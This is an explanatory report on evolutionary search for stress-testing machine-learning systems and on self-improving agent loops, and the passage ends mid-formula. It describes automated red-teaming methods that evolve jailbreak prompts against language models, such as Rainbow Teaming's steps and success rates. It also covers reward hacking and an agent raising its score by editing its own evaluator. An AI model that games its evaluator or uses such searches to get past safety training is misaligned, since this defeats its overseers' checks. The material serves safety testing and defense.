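# Evolutionary Computation for Stress Testing Machine Learning and for Controlling Self-Improving Systems

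## Evolutionary search, stress tests and self-improving systems

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science modeled on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies, scores the copies and produces the next round from those that score well. This procedure, called evolutionary search, suits problems where engineers can measure how good a design is but have no formula for improving it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, report that it has produced patentable electronic circuits and antennas that NASA flew in space.

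Evolutionary search has two uses that bear on AI safety. Researchers use it to find stress tests for another learning system, called the system under test. These are inputs or situations likely to make that system fail. Evolutionary search also drives systems that rewrite their own code and then run the new version. Both uses depend on accurate scoring. If a simulator's braking distances are wrong, a search for crashes will return crashes that no real car would have. If a test suite misses a bug, a program that rewrites itself can keep the bug and build on it.

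### The evolutionary loop

A search starts from a representation: the list of numbers, string of text or piece of code that describes one candidate. Following biology, researchers call this description a genome. Suppose the system under test is a car with automatic brakes. The brakes act after a delay of 0.5 s and then slow the car at 6 m/s², and an obstacle stands 45 m ahead. The simplest genome for a stress test is a single number, the speed v of the car when it detects the obstacle. The car covers 0.5v meters before the brakes act and v²/(2 × 6) meters afterwards, so its stopping distance is

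d = 0.5v + v²/12.

The fitness function is the rule for scoring each candidate, and the evaluator is what computes the score. Here the evaluator is a formula, but in practice it is usually a simulator. Because the goal is to find failures, a sensible fitness is the overshoot, d − 45. At 20 m/s the car needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m to stop, so it stops 1.7 m short of the obstacle and passes.

Mutation makes a small random change to a genome. If it changes 20 m/s to 21 m/s, the stopping distance becomes 10.5 + 36.75 = 47.25 m, and the car fails by 2.25 m. Crossover builds a child from pieces of two parents, so it needs a genome with at least two parts. Here the second part is the road's friction coefficient. Multiplying it by 9.81 m/s² gives the hardest possible braking, so 6 m/s² corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.61. Suppose one parent is 21 m/s at 0.61 and the other is 18 m/s at 0.45, a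 slippery road on which the car needs 45.7 m to stop and fails by 0.7 m. A child that combines the first parent's speed with the second parent's friction is 21 m/s at 0.45, and the car fails by 15.4 m.

Selection then decides which candidates have offspring, usually favoring the fitter ones, and the cycle repeats until time or money runs out. Left alone, this search would raise the speed and lower the friction until it proposed 100 m/s on ice, which is an obvious failure. On the ordinary road, the informative cases lie near 20.4 m/s, where passing turns into failing. A tester therefore has to put limits on the genome or set the search to look for something other than the single worst case.

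### Multi-objective search, novelty search and MAP-Elites

Multi-objective search ranks candidates on several objectives at once. A tester might want severe failures that happen on roads with good grip, where stopping is easier. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Among the four braking cases, 21 m/s at 0.61 dominates 20 m/s at 0.61, and 21 m/s at 0.45 dominates 18 m/s at 0.45. The two cases at 21 m/s do not dominate each other, since one has better grip and the other has a larger overshoot. Together they form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate in the population dominates.

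Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced NSGA-II, the standard algorithm of this kind, in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. NSGA-II pools the parents with an equal number of offspring and sorts the pool into fronts. The first front contains the undominated candidates, the second contains those that would be undominated if the first were removed, and so on. The algorithm adds whole fronts to the next generation in order until one no longer fits. It then fills the remaining places with the candidates from that front that have the most room around them, measured by the gap between each candidate's neighbors on every objective.

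Novelty search drops the objective altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replaced the fitness function with a measure of how far a candidate's behavior lies from behaviors that the search has already seen:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, nᵢ),

where n₁ to nₖ are the k nearest behaviors in the current population and in an archive, a permanent store of past candidates. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. The motive is deception, the tendency of some fitness functions to lead a search into dead ends. In their hard maze, several cul-de-sacs brought a simulated robot close to the goal with no way through. Evolution that rewarded closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and selection at random in 4. Novelty search, which rewarded the robot only for finishing somewhere new, solved it in 39.

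That result is partly due to the setting, because a maze has a limited number of places to end up and one of them is the goal. In stress testing, novelty alone is not enough because it measures only difference, so a separate check has to pick out the failures. If the car's behavior is defined as the point where it comes to rest, and k = 2, the severe failure of 21 m/s at 0.45 has a novelty of about 14 m relative to the other three cases. An added case of 10 m/s on the ordinary road, where the car stops harmlessly after 13.3 m, has a novelty of about 31 m.

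MAP-Elites combines the two pressures. It is the best-known form of quality-diversity search, which returns many good candidates of different kinds instead of one best. The user chooses a fitness function and a few descriptors, features by which to sort candidates, and divides each descriptor into intervals so that together they form a grid. The algorithm of Mouret and Clune fills the grid with a batch of random candidates and then repeats two steps:

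1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
2. Score the copy, find the cell to which its descriptors assign it, and store it there if the cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant.

Candidates compete only within their own cell, and the grid serves as both population and archive. In the braking example, with speed and friction as descriptors, the passing case at 20 m/s and friction 0.61 first fills the cell for speeds of 20 to 22 m/s and friction of 0.6 to 0.7. The mutant at 21 m/s falls in the same cell and replaces it because its overshoot is higher. The mild failure at 18 m/s, which the Pareto front excluded, stays in the grid because no other candidate falls in its cell. A case at 16 m/s and friction 0.55 also stays, although the car passes with 13.3 m to spare.

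| Friction coefficient | 16 to 18 m/s | 18 to 20 m/s | 20 to 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | empty | empty | 21 m/s at 0.61: fails by 2.25 m |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 16 m/s at 0.55: passes by 13.3 m | empty | empty |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | empty | 18 m/s at 0.45: fails by 0.7 m | 21 m/s at 0.45: fails by 15.4 m |

As the cells fill, an engineer can see where failures begin. A cell may be empty because no candidate can exist there or because the search has not yet produced one. If the genome contains only speed and friction, a plain sweep over those two numbers would give the same map more easily. Mouret and Clune make the same point about any problem where one can step through the descriptors directly. The algorithm is worth using when the genome also describes, for instance, a pedestrian's path, the lighting and the other traffic, so that many different scenes share one cell.

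Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three alternatives on a task in which small neural networks had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than random sampling, a conventional evolutionary algorithm and a hybrid of novelty search with local competition. It also found better individual networks than the conventional algorithm, which searches only for performance. Mouret and Clune think this is likely because the task is deceptive and the conventional algorithm has no pressure toward diversity, which is known to help with deception. They described these data as preliminary. A firmer limit is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With ten intervals per descriptor, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations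 to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, avoided this growth by dividing the space into regions whose number the user sets in advance.

### The parts of a self-improving loop

Researchers have since used the same algorithm for both of the purposes this report covers. According to Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Meta used MAP-Elites to find adversarial prompts for its Llama 3 language model, and Google used it in AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs to make mathematical discoveries. In AlphaEvolve, a language model mutates programs by reading an existing one and writing a changed version.

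Such a loop has four parts: a proposer that writes changes, an evaluator that scores the result, an archive of earlier versions from which later ones can branch, and a rule that determines which version runs next. *EliteTable* (2026), a study of evolved control programs, describes program search in terms of the proposer and evaluator. The loop becomes self-improving when an agent changes its own code, prompts, memory, tools or weights and carries the change forward.

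Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe a self-improvement loop for agent harnesses, the software around a language model that manages its memory, runs its tools and checks its work. The loop diagnoses recurring failures, proposes edits, validates the edited harness and then deploys or archives it. They write the task as a constrained optimization that maximizes the harness's expected success rate, subject to a limit on running cost and a validation gate. An edited harness passes the gate only if its code runs and its performance on held-out tasks does not fall. They also require the grading scripts and logs to be kept in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach, because an agent that can access its evaluator can raise its score by editing the evaluator.

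A self-improving system needs a rule for which version runs next, as well as a gate that rejects bad revisions. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats validation, selection, retention and the choice of version for the next edit as separate decisions. When a gate rejects a bad revision, the current version keeps running, and it may itself be unsafe. An archive can contain a correct version while the search keeps choosing a faulty one because it relies on old scores.

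Loops also differ in how much they can change. In the braking search the test cases evolve, while the rule that mutates them stays as the programmer wrote it. A more ambitious search would rewrite that rule as well. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, separate three layers: h, the policy that does the task; B, the choices that govern how h learns; and U, the procedure that revises B. With E for new experience and F for feedback, one full cycle is

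hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁; Bₜ)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁),

where A is the learning process. Since U appears on both sides of the second line, the procedure that makes the changes is itself open to change. Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It can add an instruction to run tests first, which changes h. It can revise the rule that picks its training examples, which changes B. Or it can replace the method by which it revises such rules, which changes U, and only an agent that does this and reuses the new method meets their definition of recursive self-improvement. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that evolves prompts along with the instructions for mutating them, falls short of the definition, because a fixed procedure governs how those instructions change.

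Current systems fall at different points on this scale. The loop in *Diversity over Scale* (2026) cannot change its evaluator, search rule or templates. *Escher-Loop* (2026) evolves the optimizer, and some of its evolved optimizers rewrote the way they build prompts. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent that does the task and the agent that edits it into one fully editable program, whereas the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed step for deciding what to improve. In the main experiments, however, the program could not change the evaluation or the way parents were chosen. This restriction matters for safety because, as Pu and colleagues point out, a change to the improvement mechanism can invalidate checks that the system passed earlier.

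### Lehman's joint statement of the two problems

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) was an early work, possibly the first, to discuss both the hazards of evolved systems and the use of evolution for testing. Lehman, then at Uber AI, wrote the chapter for a May 2019 workshop on genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs. It borrows five categories of accident and the running example of an office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), and supposes that evolution produced the robot's controller.

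Negative side effects are harms a system causes while pursuing a goal. For example, a robot might knock over a vase on the way to its destination because the fitness function rewards arrival and doesn't account for the vase. Lehman observes that this problem rarely arises in evolutionary robotics because the simulated worlds tend to contain walls and a target but nothing breakable.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the fitness function without achieving what it was meant to measure. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s and rewarded forward motion, early runs produced tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over. A cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it removes could learn to make messes. Researchers usually fix the fitness function and seldom publish the discarded attempts, so the literature probably understates how common the problem is.

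Scalable oversight concerns the effort that good judgment requires. Suppose a controller is being evolved to clean a carpet. Someone could inspect the carpet thoroughly after every trial, but evolution needs many trials, and a quick glance takes far less work. A controller evolved to pass a quick glance may sweep dirt under the rug. Evolutionary researchers have a partial answer in surrogate models, which are learned approximations of a fitness function. They are quicker to evaluate than the function itself, so researchers make the real measurement only at chosen points.

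Safe exploration concerns harm caused by the search itself. For example, engineers may evolve a walking robot's controller in simulation and then fine-tune it on real hardware by trying mutations. The parent controller walks safely, but its mutants may not, and one fall can wreck the robot. This category is the closest to self-modifying agents, although the chapter covers mutated controllers, not programs that edit their own code.

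Robustness to distributional shift is the ability to cope with situations absent from training. Researchers in evolutionary robotics often test a controller in the same environment where it evolved, so they learn little about how it would behave elsewhere.

Lehman left open whether this list, written for systems that optimize a stated objective, also covers open-ended evolution, which has no final objective. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) took up that question in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* and argued that open-ended search has its own safety problem, which is whether anyone can predict and direct its creativity. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance that works early in such a search may stop working as the system changes, so overseers have to keep revising it.

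To address distributional shift, Lehman suggested using evolution to test other learning systems. Evolution is good at producing many different things that all work, so quality-diversity search could generate a wide range of situations and expose rare failures that a limited training set would never reveal. The chapter cites precedents but reports no new experiment. Earlier researchers had evolved images that fooled a neural network, and in 2010 Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng had used novelty search to probe a robot's navigation system and the controller of a car's door locks. Lehman also suggested testing trained controllers on the obstacle courses from POET, a program that keeps inventing harder courses for simulated walkers.

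## What a search for failures can prove

One failed test shows that a system can fail, but a long search that finds no failure shows much less, and how much depends on how the search chose its tests. Engineers who validate aircraft and cars in simulation have precise terms for this difference that also apply to evolutionary search.

### Failure search as falsification

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks. Falsification looks for any test case that makes the system violate its specification. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure most likely to occur in normal operation. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system would fail in operation, which is the sum of p(x), the probability of meeting case x, over all failing cases.

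A search for stress tests is falsification. It looks for points where a margin function m(x) is negative, which means the system fails. For the automatic brakes described earlier, the margin is 45 − d, the overshoot with its sign reversed. It is 1.7 m at 20 m/s and −2.25 m at 21 m/s. When a specification has several conditions, the margin must combine them. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. Either separation is enough, so the margin at each moment is the larger of the horizontal gap minus 500 and the vertical gap minus 100. The margin for the whole flight is the lowest of these values.

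One negative margin refutes the claim that the system never fails, provided that the simulator models that case correctly. A tester who treats the system as a black box could prove the claim only by running every possible case, and there may be infinitely many. Formal verification can prove that failures are absent, but it needs a mathematical model of the system and often becomes unworkable for large ones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore treats falsification as a source of counterexamples and not as a proof of correctness.

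### The rule of three

Random tests can at least put a ceiling on the failure rate. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and a bound of one in a million takes three million such tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.1%.

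*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a test result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. If a model's rate of harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts is either 1% or 0.5%, a run with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, such a run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Exactly one harmful answer would then prove that the model can fail, but it would be weak evidence of how often, because it would favor the higher rate by a factor of only 1.5.

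The N in the rule is the number of independent tests, but published figures are often counts of something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks with up to 30 attempts at each, so neither number can be used directly as N.

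### Why evolved tests give no failure rate

Evolved tests break both assumptions behind the rule. Offspring resemble their parents, so the tests are not independent, and selection moves them away from the conditions the system will meet in use. If an evolutionary search starts on dry roads and its mutations seldom change the friction, 3,000 braking tests without a failure provide almost no evidence about braking on ice. Passing evolved tests counts for more than passing ordinary ones only if the search reached the regions where failures lie, and the absence of failures doesn't show whether it did.

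Counting the failures does not give a rate either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an analysis of DoppelTest, a program that generates traffic scenarios. Of its 330 scenarios, 52 ended in accidents, but only 4 of those were distinct. The others repeated them with differences in objects that did not affect how the car drove. Neither 52 out of 330 nor 4 out of 330 is an estimate of how often the car would crash on the road.

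The simplest remedy is a separate random sample. After the search, engineers freeze the system, draw new tests from its operating conditions and apply the rule of three to those tests alone. If they then change the system, or it changes itself, the result no longer applies to the version in use.

The other remedy is reweighting, known as importance sampling. The tester draws cases from a chosen distribution q that favors dangerous conditions, then multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x) to undo the bias:

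estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the tests that fail.

Suppose slippery roads make up 1% of driving and a tester runs half of 1,000 tests on them. Each slippery-road test then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 100 of the 500 slippery-road tests fail and no others do, the raw failure rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%. Even the weighted estimate is uncertain, because with no failures in 500 tests on ordinary roads, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.6% for the failure rate there, three times the estimate.

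*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two guided sampling techniques to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck and found rare failures where plain random simulation found none. But importance weights require a known sampling distribution q, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm does not supply one, because the chance of producing a given test depends on the whole history of mutation and selection. A tester can instead use the evolved failures to decide where q should be high, then draw a new sample from q.

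A search can still support two weaker statements without any sample from normal operation. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) estimates the probability that the fuzzer's next input will exercise a path through the program that no earlier input has. That probability is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input will expose a new vulnerability. The bound applies to inputs from the fuzzer, not to those from users or attackers.

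Kaur proposes calibrating the search instead. If an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to find nothing in a safe system as in an unsafe one. If it breaks 90% of both, finding nothing is not evidence either way. These rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones would require a collection of systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

### When near-failures lead to failures

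Evolutionary search beats random testing when near-failures help locate failures. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) illustrates this with a function that behaves differently only when its input x, a whole number, equals 42. If the fitness function measures the distance |x − 42|, every step toward 42 improves the score. A search that starts from 1,000, tries random steps of one up or down, and keeps only those that improve the score needs about 1,900 attempts. If the score records only whether x was 42, all other inputs score the same, so the score can't guide the search. Among the 4.3 billion values of a standard 32-bit integer, the search would then need about 2.1 billion attempts on average, even if it never repeated one.

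That average comes from a formula that Igel and Toussaint give in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for any method that never repeats a test. If n of |X| cases are failures, the expected number of tests to find the first one is (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), averaged over all the places where the failures might be. By the more general no-free-lunch theorem, all such methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the theorem to a method that climbs toward better scores and one that descends toward worse ones, and finds that they perform equally well on average over all functions.

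Few real systems resemble a random draw from all possible functions. Igel and Toussaint show that the theorem's condition fails whenever there is a limit on how sharply scores can change between neighboring cases. Braking has such a limit. Near 20 m/s, an extra 1 m/s adds about 4 m to the stopping distance, so a case with a margin of 1.7 m is close to a failure. This makes an advantage possible, but it does not show that any particular evolutionary algorithm has one.

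A search also has nothing to guide it on a plateau, where neighboring tests all get the same score. Sahin and colleagues used random walks to study how scores vary across tests of 23 web services. They list true-or-false flags and complicated preconditions in the code among the factors behind plateaus. A judge that returns only "pass" or "fail" also creates plateaus, even when near-failures could have guided the search. A tester can sometimes fix this by scoring how close each test comes to failing. For a completely isolated fault, such as a crash triggered by one exact timestamp, evolution has no advantage over random testing.

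### Runtime theory and the choice of descriptors

A small body of theory covers how many evaluations quality-diversity search needs. Its theorems are about bit strings and networks of nodes, not driving simulators, but they show why the grid matters.

In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied a simple version of MAP-Elites on strings of n bits, sorted into cells by their number of ones. With one cell for each number, the algorithm fills the grid in an expected time of order n² log n for any fitness function. If each cell instead spans k different counts, with k fixed and at least 2, the bound is of order nᵏ⁺¹, which grows exponentially with k. The bound grows because each cell keeps only its best string, which may be k simultaneous bit flips away from the next cell.

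Filling a cell is also much easier than finding the worst case in it. For strings of 100 bits, the middle cell covers about 10²⁹ strings but stores only one. If one string in that cell fails and the rest score the same, finding the failure takes exponential time. Every cell in a full map can therefore contain a failure even when all the stored cases pass.

Diversity can still help a search reach better scores. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with a conventional algorithm that has the same population size and mutation but makes each new candidate compete with the whole population. In one of the problems, set cover, the goal is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all m elements. MAP-Elites gets within a factor of ln m + 1 of the lowest weight in expected polynomial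 time. On some instances, the conventional algorithm needs exponential time even to get within a factor of 2ᵐ⁺¹/m. For 20 elements, those factors are about 4 and 105,000. MAP-Elites succeeds because it keeps partial solutions in other cells and builds on them.

Dang, Neumann and colleagues, in *Theoretical Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms with Quality Diversity*, found a similar benefit when every cell matters. They gave each pair of nodes in a network its own cell, to hold the shortest path between them. Mutation can extend a path from one cell so that it fits another, and crossover can join two shortest paths to make a third. With mutation alone, finding all the shortest paths can take time of order n⁴ for n nodes. Crossover between paths that meet end to end reduces this to n³ log n.

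All these results rely on descriptors that suit the problem. Bossek and Sudholt note that swapping the meaning of zero and one at selected positions would invalidate one of their proofs, although the underlying problem would be the same.

Coverage, the usual measure of a finished map, also depends on the descriptors and their intervals. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines it as the fraction of cells that contain a candidate. The earlier braking grid had four of its nine cells filled, a coverage of 44%. Sorted by speed alone, the same four tests fill all three columns, and coverage is 100%. With tire wear added as a third descriptor in ten intervals, they fill 4 of 90 cells, or about 4%. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the descriptors and intervals used. The map can also lose a failure caused by a factor that no descriptor records, such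 as sun glare, because a worse failure with another cause may take its cell.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the margin has been exact. For a language model, the evaluator is often another model that judges whether an answer is harmful. Even with a good judge, most of the answers it flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are real failures, and the judge catches them all but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. It then flags 298 answers, of which 198 are harmless and only 100, about 34%, are real failures.

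*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a general relation between what a judge reports and what is true:

flagged rate = F + (T − F) × true failure rate,

where T is the share of real failures that the judge flags and F is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In the example this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.98%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives back 1%, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a correction of this kind after estimating the judge's error rates from cases that people have labeled. When failures are rare, small errors in F matter a great deal. A judge with F = 2.98% would produce the same flagged rate for a system with no failures at all.

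Search makes this worse because it changes which cases reach the judge. Suppose a tester targets 1,000 harmful behaviors, only 10 of which the model can actually produce, and tries 100 variants of each prompt. If the judge errs independently on 2% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false flag across 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The search would report success on about 860 of the 990 behaviors that the model cannot produce. Even if it also found all 10 real ones, they would make up only about 1% of its reported successes. In an evolutionary search, when a prompt scores well because the judge wrongly flagged the answer, its offspring are likely to trigger the same error. The share of real failures can also rise if they are easier to reach than answers the judge wrongly flags, but the judge's score alone cannot show which has happened.

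*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods against four language models and had people label 6,642 of the answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The labelers rated 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after correction for false flags. Best-of-N selects answers by a judge's verdict, as an evolutionary search can, though none of the attacks was an evolutionary algorithm.

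Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some behaviors they were almost unanimously wrong. Collecting several flagged answers per behavior, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable. To measure the share of real failures, a tester can have people label a random sample of the cases the search returned. Labels collected before the search cannot replace this sample, because they measure the judge's errors on a different set of cases.

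## Experiments on image classifiers and language models

Image classifiers were an early target for evolutionary stress tests. They were convenient because they return a confidence score with each label, which a search can use to distinguish near-failures from clear passes without a separate judge. The networks in these experiments are long out of date, but the experiments raised questions about retraining and transfer that came up again with language models.

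### Images evolved to fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images against two networks. LeNet recognizes handwritten digits and was trained on the 60,000 digit images of MNIST. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. The search used MAP-Elites with one cell per class, and an image's fitness in each cell was the network's confidence that it belonged to that class. Each new image competed in every cell, so an image evolved for one lizard class could take over the cell for another.

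They tried two kinds of genome. The direct one listed the value of every pixel. The indirect one was a small network that computed each pixel's color from its position. Changing one part of that network can alter the whole picture, so the images it produces tend to have symmetry and repeated patterns.

Both genomes reached a median confidence of 99.99% on digits within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. Both did worse on ImageNet, where the direct genome reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. The indirect genome reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

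Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the indirect genome would produce recognizable pictures, as it had on Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images breed. Users there had evolved pictures that both people and AlexNet could name. Selecting images by the network's confidence did not give recognizable pictures, because an image needs only the features that distinguish its class from others. An image evolved as a "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water but did not show the animal. The paper's main explanation is that a network like AlexNet learns boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond anything that resembles the training photographs.

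Following the network's gradient also produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence, so evolution was not essential to this result. The gradient method requires access to the network's internals, while evolution needed only the outputs.

Many of the images also fooled other networks, though less strongly. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the evolved images, but both were over 99% confident on only about 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to between 17% and 21%.

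Nguyen and colleagues then added a class for fooling images and retrained the networks. This did not protect the digit network. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still produced new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but only when the new class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images in the fooling class. It had learned to recognize the style of images this genome produces, so its resistance may not extend to images made in another way.

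### One-pixel attacks

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) started from real photographs and changed a single pixel. Each genome had five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its color. They used differential evolution, which makes a child by adding a scaled difference between two candidates to a third. The child replaces its parent only if it scores better. With 400 candidates and at most 100 generations, an attack tried up to about 40,000 of the about 17 billion single-pixel changes possible in a 32 × 32 image.

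The result depended heavily on the test images. On Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attack changed the label of 64% to 73% of images across three networks. On the original CIFAR-10, it changed 23% to 35%. Many of the Kaggle images had blurring, rotation or stray bad pixels, and the experiment included images that the networks had already misclassified. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against AlexNet on 16% of 150 images.

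Su and colleagues also tried random pixel changes on the Kaggle images. These succeeded on 50%, 42% and 16% of images for the three networks, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% for differential evolution. For the first two networks, pixels that change the label were common enough to find by chance. The size of evolution's advantage is uncertain because the paper reports 100 tries per image for random search in one place and 80,000 evaluations for both methods in another.

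Later work counted successful attacks more strictly and made narrower claims. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counted an attack as successful only if the network had classified the original image correctly. It also pointed out that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks, which spread small changes over many pixels, may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of general robustness. In 2017, Su and colleagues had already described defenses, including adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, and filters that detect altered images, but they reported that slightly modified attacks could get past many defenses.

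### Rainbow Teaming

Testers of language models look for prompts that draw harmful answers from a model trained to refuse, a practice called red teaming. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use quality-diversity search for it. Their grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspelling, which made 100 cells. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, served as both mutator and judge. Each round had four steps:

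1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive and choose a different cell as its destination, favoring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. Have the mutator rewrite the prompt for the destination's risk category and then for its attack style. Discard the result if it is too similar to the parent.
3. Send the new prompt to the target model.
4. Have the judge compare the answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and keep the prompt that drew the more harmful one.

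Ordinary MAP-Elites measures a candidate's descriptors after creating it. Rainbow Teaming instead chooses the cell before generating the candidate, which avoids classifier errors and stops the mutator from leaving out whole categories. However, a candidate may not match its cell's label, because the label comes from the instruction given to the mutator.

The judge compares two answers because a numerical score is prone to reward hacking. In a variant of the search, Samvelyan and colleagues decided which prompt to keep using the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. This variant had a higher success rate than the standard version when Llama Guard judged the answers, but a lower one when GPT-4 did. The variant also stopped improving once the scores neared their maximum of 1.

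After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The rate was at least 90% for larger versions of Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. These are averages over three runs. Each run took 14,000 calls to the three models, with at least 16 prompts per call. Over the 2,000 rounds, the mutator therefore wrote at least 32,000 drafts to fill 100 cells.

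Reusing earlier prompts helped. The full method beat a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cells. A separate experiment searched for trivia questions that a small model answered wrongly and a larger one answered better. With reuse, the search filled 97% of the grid with a mean fitness of 0.91, while writing questions from scratch filled 90% with a mean of 0.79.

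To test whether adversarial prompts found by search could help make a model safer, Samvelyan and colleagues ran 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the searches and tested it on the 300 from the other three. The attack success rate on those 300, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3% (one prompt). Scores on two general benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for knowledge, each fell by less than one percentage point.

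A new search against the fine-tuned model still reached 39%. This figure is more useful than the 0.3% for a model about to go into service, because it measures resistance to an attacker who adapts, whereas the 300 test prompts had evolved against the old model. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and fine-tuning to lower the 39%. Nguyen and colleagues' 15 rounds on digits suggest that this might not happen, although image classifiers and language models may differ here.

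### Training specialized attackers

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write attacks instead of evolving individual prompts. Once trained, an attacker can produce new prompts with little compute. The paper used four attackers, all starting from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Its grid had 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. Each attacker worked on its own share of the styles, and every 400 training steps the method reassigned the styles according to which ones each attacker produced most often.

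At each step, an attacker receives a category c and a style s and writes a prompt x. Its reward is the average, over the target's answers y, of

P(c | x, y) × P(s | x) × r(x, y),

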